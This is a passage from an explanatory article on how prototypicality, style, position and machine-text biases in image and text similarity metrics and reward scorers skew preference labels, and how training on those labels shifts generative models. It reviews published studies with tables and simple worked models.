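In psychology, a prototypical member of a category is one that people see as especially representative, so a robin is a more prototypical bird than a penguin. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested whether scores favour images of prototypical members even when the images contradict the prompt.

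Each prompt in the ProtoBias benchmark names only a broad category and one detail that is easy to check. One prompt asks for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows an unusual animal, such as a cockroach, with the right detail, while the wrong image shows a typical animal, such as a cat, with that detail changed. The change is to a number, colour or position, and always involves a minor part of the scene. Other prompts concern objects, such as a bean bag and a chair, or people. In the prompts about people, the typical image follows a stereotype linking a religion, nationality or sexual orientation to traits such as wealth or intellect.

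Language models wrote the descriptions, three image generators rendered them, and two vision-language models checked each image against its own full description. This left 45,400 pairs. Six annotators then judged 900 of them by the match with the prompt alone, and were told not to favour common or attractive images. The table shows the percentage of those 900 pairs in which each score, or the majority of annotators, put the correct image first.

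| Judge or score | Animals | Objects | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91 | 82 | 86 |
| CLIPScore | 25 | 32 | 28 |
| AlignScore | 51 | 32 | 34 |
| BLIPv2Score | 33 | 43 | 39 |
| PickScore | 32 | 31 | 34 |
| HPSv2 | 25 | 38 | 38 |
| ImageReward | 52 | 62 | 48 |
| VQAScore | 51 | 55 | 47 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 56 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B as judge | 27 | 32 | 38 |

AlignScore and BLIPv2Score compare embeddings, as CLIPScore does. VQAScore puts the prompt to a model as a question about the image.

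A score that ignored both the error and the animal would be right about half the time, but CLIPScore was right only 25% of the time on animals, which means that it systematically favours the typical image. Two measures of visual quality gave the correct and wrong images almost identical averages, so better rendering is an unlikely cause. But a cat probably fills more of a picture than a cockroach does, so object size could contribute.

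An example with invented similarities shows how the wrong image can score higher. Suppose the image of the cockroach with one branch has a cosine similarity of 0.240 to the prompt. The cat's image gains 0.030 because a cat is a more typical animal. It shows two branches, so it loses 0.004, CLIP's average gap for a wrong number in the caption test. Its similarity is then 0.266. Multiplying by 2.5 gives CLIPScores of 0.600 for the cockroach and 0.665 for the cat, so a program would record the wrong image as preferred. If the error had lowered the similarity by 0.037, the average gap for a wrong object, the cat would have scored 0.583, less than the cockroach.

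The results for the two model judges are harder to interpret because the judges rated each image separately on a four-point scale, and Roy and colleagues counted a tie as a failure. If GPT-5 overlooked an extra branch, it might well have given both images the top mark. Its result of 51–56% shows that it often failed to identify the correct image, but not that it favoured the typical one.

As a first remedy, Roy and colleagues tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,000 other pairs to score the correct image higher. The resulting model, ProtoScore, was right on 95% of the animal pairs, 98% of the object pairs and 91% of the pairs with people. However, the correct image shows the unusual subject in every training pair, so the model could have learned just to favour unusual subjects. It agreed with people only slightly more than chance would produce, and on objects it chose the intended image more often than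 people did.

Tests on other data suggest ProtoScore learned more than this shortcut. On Winoground, where a model must match two images with two captions that use the same words in a different order, ProtoScore got 64.2% of the sets completely right, compared with 46.0% for VQAScore. But on TIFA160, which compares scores with human ratings of generated images, ProtoScore agreed with people less often than VQAScore did (68.4% vs. 71.2%).

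## What phrasing do text similarity measures favour?

Text similarity measures tend to favour text in the same style as the reference. Many also rank plain, encyclopedic prose above informal or emotional prose with the same content, and in long texts they give the opening more weight than the rest. Depending on their training, some measures rank machine-written passages above human-written ones. Topic affects the scores more than style does, so these biases matter most when the candidates say nearly the same thing, as several outputs for one prompt often do.

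### How phrasing enters the score

In *Content vs. Form*, Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026) reproduce part of a school essay and several rewrites by GPT-4o, which they asked to change the quality of the writing but keep the content. The table compares a clause from the original, "teachers believe students should continue learning after the school year ends", with its lowest-quality rewrite and with a version that reverses the meaning by changing one word.

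| Compared with the original clause | Meaning | Shared words | Cosine of word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Teachers think students gotta keep learning after school is done" | Same | 5 | 0.48 |
| Teachers believe students should stop learning after the school year ends | Opposite | 10 | 0.91 |

These scores use a simple text embedding with one entry per word that counts how often the word occurs. The original has 11 different words and the rewrite has 10, and they share 5, so their cosine similarity is 5/√(11 × 10), or about 0.48. The false version also has 11 different words and shares 10 with the original, so its similarity is 10/11, or about 0.91. A program that used this score to label preferences would label the false version as preferred.

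A trained embedding should do better on the rewrite, because it gives "think" and "believe" similar representations. It may not do much better on the false version because, as with CLIP and its captions, a model learns to separate two sentences reliably only if its training data includes pairs that differ in the same way. The word counts show how a change of style can outweigh a change of fact, but not how often this happens with trained embeddings.

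The problem remains after training because cosine similarity uses every entry of the two embeddings. If some entries vary with formality and others with the facts, a mismatch in either lowers the score, and the formula has no setting to exclude formality. *Focus On Facts* (2026) tries to solve this by making the embedding itself sensitive to facts but not to style.

### Which writing styles rank higher

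*Writing Style Matters* (Cao, 2024) tested how style affects retrieval, where a program embeds a search query and many passages and ranks the passages by their similarity to the query. The queries were real Google searches, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that answers it. GPT-4o rewrote every passage in nine styles, including a simple one, a technical one, a motivational one and one full of emojis and slang. Each embedding model then ranked the original and the nine rewrites. If style made no difference, every version would rank 5.5 on average.

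Most of the recent embedding models ranked the original Wikipedia text or the simple version highest. They tended to rank four styles lowest: emojis and slang, a motivational tone, friendly anecdotes, and emotive storytelling. The last three also made the passages longer, so length could explain part of their low ranks. The slang version was about as long as the original, so its low rank is better evidence that style affects the ranking. That evidence still depends on GPT-4o having kept every fact when it rewrote the text as slang.

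Cao measures the strength of these preferences by multiplying the gap between the best and worst average ranks by the standard deviation of the ranks. A model that always put the ten versions in the same order would score about 26. gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct scored highest, at 19.3, and almost always put the original first. LLM2Vec-Llama-2-7b scored 1.35, close to the 1.10 for BM25, a traditional formula based on matching words. The three most biased models were all among the best on a standard embedding benchmark.

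The base model seems to matter less than the later training. SFR-Embedding-2_R and a version of LLM2Vec both start from Mistral-7B, but SFR-Embedding-2_R was far more biased. SFR-Embedding-2_R and multilingual-e5-large-instruct were the only two models trained partly on text generated by language models, and also the only two to rank the simple style highest. With only two such models, it is just a plausible guess that the generated training text explains this preference.

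When GPT-4o also rewrote the queries, most models ranked highest the passages whose style matched the query. They ranked the slang passages highest for queries with emojis and slang, although they had ranked them low for ordinary queries. This is the most relevant result for a score that compares an output with a reference, because it means the reference sets the favoured style as well as the content. The exceptions were gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which kept favouring the original passages, and the two models trained partly on generated text, which kept favouring the simple ones.

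*ABNIRML* (2020) also found no style that every model favours. It used sentences from Yahoo Answers that people had edited to be more or less formal. Two neural rankers, EPIC and T5, favoured the formal versions in the entertainment section and neither version in the family section. A ranker based on the language model BERT favoured the informal versions in the family section.

### Correct answers and suitable summaries

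Developers also measure correctness by similarity to a known answer. Cao tested this with answers from four language models, keeping only answers that human annotators had marked as correct. Most embedding models gave higher scores to FlanT5, which gave the shortest answers, than to Llama 2 or GPT-3.5. For one question about a film's title, the reference answer is "Fifty Pills". FlanT5 gave just those two words, which guarantees a cosine similarity of 1. GPT-3.5 put the title in a full sentence with the words "John Hensley appeared in Theo Avgerinos' movie". When cosine similarity is calculated from word counts, that full sentence scores 0.47, while a wrong title such as "Fifty Nights" would score 0.50.

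The scores from multilingual-e5-large-instruct differed least between the four sources, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The model may be less sensitive to the style of an answer, or its scores for all texts may lie close together, in which case small differences could still decide which answer wins. The published comparison includes only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the model distinguishes them from wrong ones.

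A small study of summaries shows that a similarity score can track the amount of rewriting much better than it tracks people's opinion of a text. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) gave 30 people summaries written by GPT-4o and assigned each person an audience, either children watching television or busy managers. Participants rated how appropriate each summary was from 0 to 100, then edited it to suit their audience. The researchers calculated the BERTScore between each summary and its edited version.

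The ratings had a correlation of only 0.37 with BERTScore. Gröner and Chiou had intended BERTScore to measure whether the two summaries contained the same information, but its correlation with edit distance, which counts the tokens a person inserted, deleted or replaced, was −0.92. In this task, BERTScore therefore added little to a simple count of changes.

Flaws in BERTScore only partly explain its low correlation with the ratings. A participant who considered a summary unsuitable but didn't bother to rewrite it would produce a low rating and a high score. The researchers had already excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, but they still saw signs of fatigue in one group, whose members mostly just deleted sentences. Someone starting from a blank page might also have written something quite different. How well similarity scores predict choices between two outputs is a separate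 question.

### How much style an embedding contains

General-purpose embeddings represent style poorly, even though style affects their scores. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compares 40 ways of representing text on 96 datasets, with tasks that include finding other texts by the same author, detecting machine-written text and grouping texts by genre or dialect. LUAR-CRUD, an embedding trained to recognize authors, had the best overall score, 50.8 out of 100. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a leading general-purpose model, scored 34.7, while a weighted count of short sequences of words and characters scored 41.5.

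In the simplest form of one of the tasks, a model gets a text and has to pick which of two others has the same style, when the wrong one has the same topic. The three general-purpose embeddings in the main results were right 14.6% to 23.1% of the time, compared with 44.0% for StyleDistance, which was trained to separate style from content. The general-purpose models therefore usually chose the text with the same topic over the one with the same style.

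This limits how far the results on retrieval apply. A formal text about tax will probably score as more similar to a casual text about tax than to a formal text about football. But outputs for the same prompt normally share their topic, so a difference in style competes only with smaller differences, such as a wrong date or a missing condition. Rivera Soto and colleagues did not compare the effect of style with that of a single changed fact, which is the comparison that matters for preference labels.

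Another test shows that the embeddings retain some information about style. Simple classifiers were trained to predict measurable features of a text from its embedding, with each feature divided into five equally common ranges, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right 43–49% of the time on the general-purpose embeddings and 58% on StyleDistance. These percentages don't measure how much style changes a similarity score because, as with CLIP's embeddings, a classifier can find information that cosine similarity uses poorly.

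Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, compared the influence of style and topic more directly. They took 73 texts in which Raymond Queneau tells the same story of a bus journey in different styles, and 73 very short news items by Félix Fénéon, which cover many topics in one style. They then had GPT-4o rewrite Queneau's texts in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's in Queneau's many styles. This produced groups in which only the topic varied, only the style varied, both varied or neither varied.

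The researchers measured how widely each group's embeddings spread around their centre. Varying the topic increased the spread more than varying the style did for 11 of 12 models in English and 9 of 12 in French. Giving Fénéon's items different styles increased the spread for every model in both languages. But for the English bus story, the varied versions were significantly closer together than the uniform ones in six models. These distances came from a two-dimensional projection, which can distort them, so the results are better evidence of a general pattern than of how any one model behaves.

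Style is hard to separate from content in ordinary writing, as the school essays show. Kunievsky and Pertusi studied 20,759 essays by American students, which trained raters had scored from 1 to 6. They represented content with a BERT embedding and style with 355 measurements of syntax, vocabulary and cohesion. The predicted scores of richer and poorer students differed in much the same way whether a model used only the style measurements or all the inputs, so the content embedding and the style measurements probably contain much of the same information about the scores.

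Such an overlap shows that calling an embedding a "content" variable doesn't remove style from an analysis, but it does not prove that the embedding encodes style. Students who argue well also tend to write well, so even a perfect measure of content would help to predict style, and vice versa. Some of the style measurements also reflect content, because they record how similar in meaning the paragraphs are.

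The choice of embedding adds to the uncertainty. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that models like BERT, when not tuned for similarity, capture more style than any general-purpose embedding they tested. The version in the essay study also processes only the first 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. Essays by richer students averaged 451 words and those by poorer students 368, so the embedding probably left out the ending more often for richer students.

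Richer students scored 0.67 points higher on average than poorer students. To separate style from content, Kunievsky and Pertusi had GPT-4o rewrite every essay in the same set of styles and scored the results with a model of the raters. About 69% of the gap remained, which they attribute to content. They attribute 26% to style and 5% to differences in how the two groups' essays were scored. These estimates depend on GPT-4o keeping the content the same. A second check by GPT-4o rejected 0.27% of the lowest-quality rewrites but 3.96% of the highest-quality ones, so polishing an essay seems to change its argument more often than roughening it does. The check may also have missed changes, since the same model did the rewriting.

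### Do retrievers favour machine-written text?

Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers rank passages written by language models above human-written passages with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, confirmed this for several older models, then noticed that all of them had been trained on MS MARCO, a large, human-written collection of search queries and passages. So they tested four retrievers before and after training on it.

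The tests used two collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NQ320K (Google queries), in which the language model Llama 2 had rewritten every passage. Each ranking included both the human and machine versions. The table gives the percentage of queries for which a correct passage of each kind came first.

| Retriever and collection | Before: human | Before: machine | After: human | After: machine |
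|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | 27.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 31.0 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | 23.5 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| E5, SciFact | 5.3 | 20.3 | 9.3 | 13.7 |
| E5, NQ320K | 33.2 | 19.7 | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | 21.7 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | 7.7 | 21.8 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All, SciFact | 24.7 | 22.7 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All, NQ320K | 10.6 | 28.4 | 8.7 | 9.2 |

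Before training, human-written passages led in four of the eight cases. Afterwards, machine-written passages led in seven. Xion and Nejdl conclude that the preference comes from training and is not inherent in this kind of retriever. The mixed results before training are good evidence that it is not inherent.

The claim that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts models towards machine-written text is less well supported. In three of the eight cases, machine-written passages had a smaller lead after training or lost it. Some retrievers also became much worse at finding any correct passage. AugTriever TQGen+ ranked a correct passage first for 46% of the SciFact queries before training and for under 10% afterwards. After training, that passage was machine-written for about 20 of the 300 queries and human-written for 9. Contriever is the clearest case of a shift, because it stayed accurate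 and switched from favouring human text to favouring machine text on both collections.

Training on one of the test collections also had a large effect. After training on the human-written NQ320K passages, all four models favoured human text on that collection. Contriever, for example, ranked a human passage first for 41.7% of queries and a machine passage first for 14.6%. When it was trained on Llama 2's versions of the passages instead, the figures were 22.1% and 36.7%. On SciFact, training on human text gave mixed results, so knowing that the training passages were written by humans is not enough to predict which kind of text a model will favour.

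Earlier research had suggested that retrievers favour predictable text, which language models tend to produce. Xion and Nejdl tested this by adding a word-prediction layer to each trained retriever and checking whether the more predictable passage of a pair also got the higher similarity score. It did about half the time, and only 42.2% of the time for Contriever on SciFact before the MS MARCO training. This counts against predictability as a general explanation. However, the added layer was not trained with the altered retriever, so it may have measured predictability poorly.

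Cao's results also show that text similarity measures do not always favour machine-written text. The newer embedding models ranked the original Wikipedia passages above GPT-4o's default rewrites. Some of these models may have learned from the same passages, which would fit the effect of training on NQ320K, but neither study tested this.

Language models used as judges can also favour machine-written text, but instructions can sometimes remove this preference. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that GPT-3.5 gave machine-written passages higher marks when asked to rate their quality, but not when asked to rate how well they answered a question.

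### Position in a long text

The beginning of a long text affects its embedding more than the rest does. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless filler into articles, essays, reviews and online posts, then compared the new embeddings with the originals. They grouped the models by how they represent word order. The table gives the average cosine similarity when filler made up 20% of the resulting text.

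| Method of representing word order | Filler at the start | Filler at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed vector for each position | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotation of the embedding (RoPE) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| Lower attention to distant words (ALiBi) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

Deleting half of the sentences from the start lowered the median similarity by 10.6% more than deleting them from the end. However, the researchers cut off the end of any text that exceeded a model's length limit, so changes at the end of the longest texts may never have reached the model. This would exaggerate the difference.

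The researchers also estimated how much each sentence contributes to a text's embedding by reconstructing it as a weighted sum of the sentences' embeddings. Earlier sentences got larger weights even after the sentences were shuffled, so the effect does not come only from writers putting important points first. The effect was small, with correlations between position and weight ranging from −0.08 to −0.13, so position explained less than 2% of the variation in weight.

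Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, avoided the problem of cut-off endings by joining three to six Wikipedia articles into documents that fitted within the models' limit of 8,192 tokens. They joined each set of articles in every possible order and compared each document's embedding with the embedding of each article alone. Because every article appeared in every position, differences in content could not explain the result.

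Both tested models represented the first article best, in all six languages and at every length. They usually represented the second and third worst, so representation did not decline steadily with position. English articles kept more of their influence in later positions than German ones did. However, the design produces many documents from little material. For example, the 1,080 documents with five articles come from only nine sets, each arranged in all 120 possible orders.

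When these measures supply preference labels, a candidate that closely matches the opening of a long reference could beat one that is more accurate further on. Lee and colleagues suspect that this bias towards openings comes from training on texts with their endings cut off, which trains models more on early positions. Schuhmacher and colleagues examined one model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes. They divided the text into blocks of 128 tokens and found that the first block received the most attention. When they equalised the total attention given to each block, without retraining the model, the later articles in the text were better represented. The original attention matched the bias only partly, so it is unlikely to be the whole cause.

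## How does a bias in a score pass into labels and trained models?

A biased score changes which of two outputs gets the preference label, and training then makes the model produce more of whatever the score overvalues. Collecting more labels does not remove the bias. When researchers trained the same image generator on labels from different scorers, the resulting images differed in brightness, detail and colour. The size of the effect depended heavily on the starting generator.

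### A simple model of a biased score

A biased score can be written as a sum:

s = q + b·a

Here q is the quality the developer wants to measure, a is the amount of some irrelevant attribute such as formal phrasing, and b is the weight the score gives this attribute.

Suppose output A has quality 1.0 and lacks the attribute (a = 0), while output B has quality 0.8 and has the attribute (a = 1). If the bias b is 0.5, A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.3, so B is labeled as preferred although A is better. This happens whenever b times the worse output's lead in the attribute exceeds its deficit in quality. A small bias therefore mostly flips labels between candidates of nearly equal quality, which are common when one model generates all the candidates from the same prompt.

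Suppose that q and a vary independently, each following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). With b = 0.5, the score mislabels about 15% of randomly chosen pairs, and every error favors the output with more of the attribute. As a result, the preferred output has more of the attribute in about 65% of all pairs, whereas random errors would leave this figure at 50%.

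### Why more labels do not remove a bias

The Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the scores, shows why random errors average out while a bias does not. For a biased score, it gives:

log(odds that A beats B) = (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (attribute of A − attribute of B)

The first case has only random errors, with b = 0. If A is better by 1, it wins 73% of the time. If a careless annotator flips 15% of the labels at random, A still wins 66% of the time. A reward model fitted to these labels would estimate the gap at 0.67 instead of 1, but it would still rank A higher. When the outputs are equally good, the random flips favor neither.

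If two outputs are equally good and only one has the attribute, a bias of b = 0.5 makes that one win 62% of the time. Nothing in the labels distinguishes this bias from a real preference, so a reward model fitted to thousands of them will learn to score outputs with the attribute 0.5 higher. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

Many labelling programs always mark the higher-scoring output as preferred. When two outputs are equally good, the one with the attribute is then always preferred, even if b is tiny, and basic DPO gives these pairs full weight however small the score difference.

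### How far selection and training shift the outputs

The same model gives the size of the shift in best-of-n selection. The highest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so choosing by quality alone would raise quality by 1.77. When b is 0.5, the score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.5²), or 1.118, so the winner's average score is 1.77 × 1.118, or about 1.97. Each point of score corresponds on average to 1/1.25, or 0.8, points of quality and 0.5/1.25, or 0.4, points of the attribute. Choosing by score therefore raises quality by 1.58 and the attribute by 0.79.

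The loss of quality is modest, but the attribute shifts by most of a standard deviation. If a developer pairs the best of the 16 outputs with the worst, as some of the studies below do, both gaps double, and the preferred output leads by 3.16 in quality and 1.58 in the attribute.

The outcome is worse when the candidates differ less in quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, and nothing else changes, the winner's quality rises by only 0.62, while the attribute rises by 1.25. Interpreting a value of b therefore requires knowing how much the candidates vary.

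When reinforcement learning includes a penalty on drift from the original model, the ideal trained model produces each output with a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Karthik, Coskun and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that DPO is equivalent to this kind of reinforcement learning, so the formula also applies to DPO training on labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

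Suppose 30% of a model's outputs have the attribute, and those outputs are no better or worse than the rest. The odds of the attribute are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If b/β = 2, training multiplies the odds by exp(2), or 7.39, to give 3.17, so the attribute appears in about 76% of outputs after training. Halving the penalty β would raise b/β to 4 and the share to 96%.

### Drift and collapse

This simple model predicts drift but not collapse, in which nearly all of a trained model's outputs become alike. Two outputs with the same reward keep their relative frequencies, so the outputs that have the attribute stay as varied as before. If the attribute varies by degree and follows a standard normal distribution, training raises its average by b/β and leaves its spread unchanged.

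Collapse requires a further condition, such as a penalty so weak that a few outputs with the highest rewards dominate. Repeated training can have the same effect if each round penalizes drift from the previous round's model instead of the original. In the example above, the attribute's share would rise from 30% to 76%, then 96%, then 99.4%. Always labeling the higher-scoring output as preferred can also lead to collapse, because the Bradley–Terry model can match a 100% chance of winning only with an infinite difference in reward. The penalty then no longer limits drift, and the trained model keeps changing until training stops.

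The formula also assumes that b stays constant. In practice, a score may become less reliable as outputs become less like the data it was fitted on, so that training produces odd outputs with extremely high scores. The training procedure itself can also narrow the range of outputs, if the model reaches one high-scoring kind early and stops generating others. Some image generators have collapsed when trained on preference scores.

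*FABRIC* shows that variety can fall even when the generator's weights don't change. Its simulated users had target images from a website where people share their favourite generations, and gave feedback for three rounds of four images each. The generator drew on internal representations of the liked and disliked images while it produced the next batch. The images became more similar to the target, but the variety within each batch fell drastically. Randomly dropping 30% of the words in the prompt restored much of the variety but made the images less similar to the target.

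The method pulls new images towards the liked ones no matter how the user chooses them, so this loss of variety is not evidence of a bias in CLIP, which chose the liked images in this experiment. But CLIP also measured the variety and the similarity to the target, so the experiment could not detect any feature that CLIP overlooks.

### How developers turn similarity into labels

*CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP to make vision-language models hallucinate less, that is, describe fewer things that contradict the image. Small models wrote several captions for each of 2.9 million images, and CLIP ranked the captions by their similarity to the image. Filtering left 750,000 pairs for DPO. About 50,000 of them paired a right answer to a question with a wrong one. For these, a language model decided which answer was right, and CLIP only helped to discard poor examples.

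Several of the filters guard against biases in CLIP. Pictures of text got higher similarity scores than pictures of people, objects or scenes, so the researchers removed some of the text pictures before applying a minimum score. They removed long captions because CLIP had learned mainly from short ones, and paired only captions of similar length. They also required a minimum gap between the two captions' similarity scores, which excludes near ties that a small bias could decide. But they then chose the pair with the widest gap for each image, and that gap can come from a difference in b·a as well as in quality.

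Before training, Ouali and colleagues checked whether CLIP could correct the mistakes of LLaVA-1.5, one of the models they wanted to improve. GPT-4 added errors to 1,000 accurate captions, and the researchers kept the 256 false captions to which LLaVA-1.5 assigned a higher likelihood than the true ones. CLIP scored the true caption higher in 83% of cases when the error was an invented object, and in at least 59% when it was a wrong attribute or relation. The cases were deliberately hard, but the results suggest that the labels are much more reliable about which objects are present than about other details.

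Training still helped overall. LLaVA-1.5's score on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, rose from 83.5 to 89.6, and the share of invented objects in its descriptions fell from 7.8% to 3.7%. The smallest model's score rose from 81.4 to 85.3, but only because it answered questions about images better. The share of invented objects in its descriptions rose from 3.8% to 4.2%, and its accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 52.1% to 47.8%. The reduced number of text images may have contributed to this drop in accuracy, though the two larger models of the same family hardly changed on these questions.

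This improvement depended on the choice of scorer. When an older CLIP model ranked the captions, the smallest model ended at 79.8 on AMBER, worse than before training. The older CLIP is closely related to the trained model's image encoder. A likely explanation is that a scorer cannot correct errors it shares with the model, but the older CLIP's lower general quality could also explain the result.

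An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *AGFSync*, combined several scores to label images. A generator made eight images for each prompt, and the highest and lowest scorers became a pair. The combined score was:

score = 0.35 × question score + 0.55 × CLIP score + 0.10 × aesthetic score

The question score is the percentage of questions about the prompt's content that a vision-language model answers correctly from the image. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity times 100, and the aesthetic score also runs from 0 to 100.

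The questions may decide more labels than CLIP does, even though CLIP has the largest weight, because a score's influence also depends on how much it varies between candidates. If a prompt has ten questions, one wrong answer lowers an image's combined score by 3.5 points. The image's CLIP score would have to be 6.4 points higher to make up for this. That is probably a large difference for images made from the same prompt, since the average CLIP score was about 27 and training raised it by only 0.3.

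An and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on labels from each score separately. The table shows the average scores of the images each trained model produced.

| Source of the labels | CLIP score | Question score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.0 | 77.1 | 48.0 |
| CLIP only | 27.2 | 77.7 | 47.3 |
| Questions only | 27.1 | 77.4 | 45.7 |
| Aesthetic score only | 27.0 | 76.8 | 48.6 |
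| PickScore only | 27.1 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| All three combined | 27.3 | 78.7 | 49.1 |

Training on labels from the questions alone lowered the aesthetic score by 2.3 points, although the questions are not about beauty. This may be because images that clearly show every requested item tend to be plainer. Training can spread an attribute that the score does not directly reward if the attribute often accompanies something the score does reward.

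Some differences don't fit the simple model. The aesthetic score rose more when it made up 10% of the combined score than when it alone determined the labels, and labels from CLIP raised the question score more than labels from the question score itself did. Some of these small differences may be variation between training runs. In a separate check, GPT-4 Vision compared images from before and after training with the combined score and selected the later ones as better in 62–68% of cases, depending on the generator.

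### How often text similarity agrees with people

The agreement between a similarity measure and human choices limits how accurate its labels can be. *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) measured this agreement on 64,832 comparisons in which people chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Each measure's prediction was the summary it scored as more similar to the original post. The predictions matched the human choices 66.8–71.4% of the time for five embedding models and 57.4–61.1% of the time for four traditional measures, which compare words or characters. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

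Even the best embedding model would therefore mislabel more than a quarter of the pairs. People also disagree with each other about summaries, so no measure could reach 100%, but you can't tell from the agreement rate what kind of errors a measure makes. If a single attribute caused all the errors of a measure that agrees with people 71.4% of the time, b in the model above would be about 1.26, and the measure would respond more to the attribute than to quality. A measure with random errors could have the same agreement rate and be much safer to train on.

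Separate ratings of the summaries suggest which kinds of errors are likely. Scores from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which agreed with people most often, had a correlation of about 0.39 with ratings of overall quality and 0.38 with coverage, but only 0.26 with accuracy and 0.19 with coherence. Goel and colleagues report much higher values because they rescaled the correlations to run from 0 to 1. Training on this model's labels would probably improve coverage more than accuracy or coherence. It might also favour longer summaries, which have room to cover more of the post, but the ratings don't test this.

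### The same generator with different labels

The most direct test of how a scorer's bias spreads is to change only the source of the labels. The extended 2026 version of *Follow-Your-Preference* did this for inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of an image. Two models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, each produced 16 versions of every missing region. Each of nine scorers picked the best and worst versions. The researchers then trained a copy of each model on each scorer's pairs, and other copies on randomly chosen pairs, all with the same settings. GPT-4 rated the results out of 100 for appearance, structure and match with the prompt.

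On one of the two benchmarks, BrushNet's rating was 79.4 before training and 79.2 after training on random pairs. PickScore labels raised it to 82.7, but HPSv2 labels raised it only to 79.9. For FLUX.1 Fill, which started at 83.9, HPSv2 labels did slightly better than PickScore labels (84.7 vs. 84.2). That gap of 0.5 is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of repeated GPT-4 ratings, which was about 0.4 for the untrained FLUX.1 Fill. CLIPScore labels barely changed either model's rating.

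The researchers noticed that models trained on HPSv2 labels produced bright, detailed and vivid images, while PickScore labels led to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. GPT-4's ratings of these attributes agree:

| Model | Source of the labels | Brightness | Complexity of composition | Vividness of colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
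| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

Another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, ranked the results in the same order but with smaller gaps. The gaps for BrushNet may partly reflect how strongly the researchers trained each copy. In later experiments, they tuned the settings for each scorer and used a learning rate 100 times higher for HPSv2 than for PickScore. If the ratings in the table come from those copies, the HPSv2 copy had also moved much further from the starting model.

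These ratings don't include the untrained models, so they show that the two sets of labels had different effects, but not that the effects were in opposite directions. The comparison with equal settings offers some evidence of opposite effects for BrushNet. Training on PickScore labels lowered its average HPSv2 score to 27.3, compared with 27.5 for both the untrained copy and the one trained on random pairs. For FLUX.1 Fill, training on PickScore labels raised the score slightly.

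Whether the same bias helps or harms may depend on the starting model. BrushNet already produces vivid images, so more colour makes them look unnatural, while FLUX.1 Fill's plainer images can benefit from it. The formula s = q + b·a treats the attribute as irrelevant at every level, but brightness and colour are better described as having a suitable range. Always rewarding more of them improves an image only until the image reaches that range.

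This also fits the results with more data. As the researchers increased the number of candidates or training pairs labelled by HPSv2, scores from HPSv2 and several related scorers kept rising, but GPT-4 ratings eventually fell sharply. The related scores did not reflect the problem, probably because those scorers share some of HPSv2's biases. GPT-4 is also imperfect, but it agreed with people on 86% of a sample of pairs, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore. Averaging the rankings of all nine scorers reduced the problem.

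To find where the biases came from, the researchers had GPT-4 rate 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training data. In the HPSv2 data, the images that people had chosen rated higher than the rejected ones by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In the PickScore data, all three differences were between −0.2 and 0.2. The differences in the HPSv2 data are a good explanation of why HPSv2 favours bright and vivid images. The PickScore data doesn't explain why PickScore favours dim and muted ones, because training on pairs with almost no difference in these attributes should produce no preference either way.

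Karthik and colleagues compared synthetic labels with human ones by training the image generator SDXL on each with DPO and measuring how well it followed long prompts. It scored 74.7 before training, 76.7 with human labels, 78.0 with HPSv2 labels and 78.8 with labels that combined five scorers. However, the human labels were for an older collection of images, while the scorers labelled new images from four more recent generators. The better images may therefore explain much of the synthetic labels' advantage.

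Random labels on the new images raised the score to 75.7, so about a quarter of the improvement from the combined labels did not depend on which image the scorers preferred. In the inpainting study, where each model learned from its own images, random labels produced almost no improvement. A comparison between trained and untrained models can therefore overstate the value of the labels unless it also includes a model trained on random labels.

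### When a reward model values what people don't

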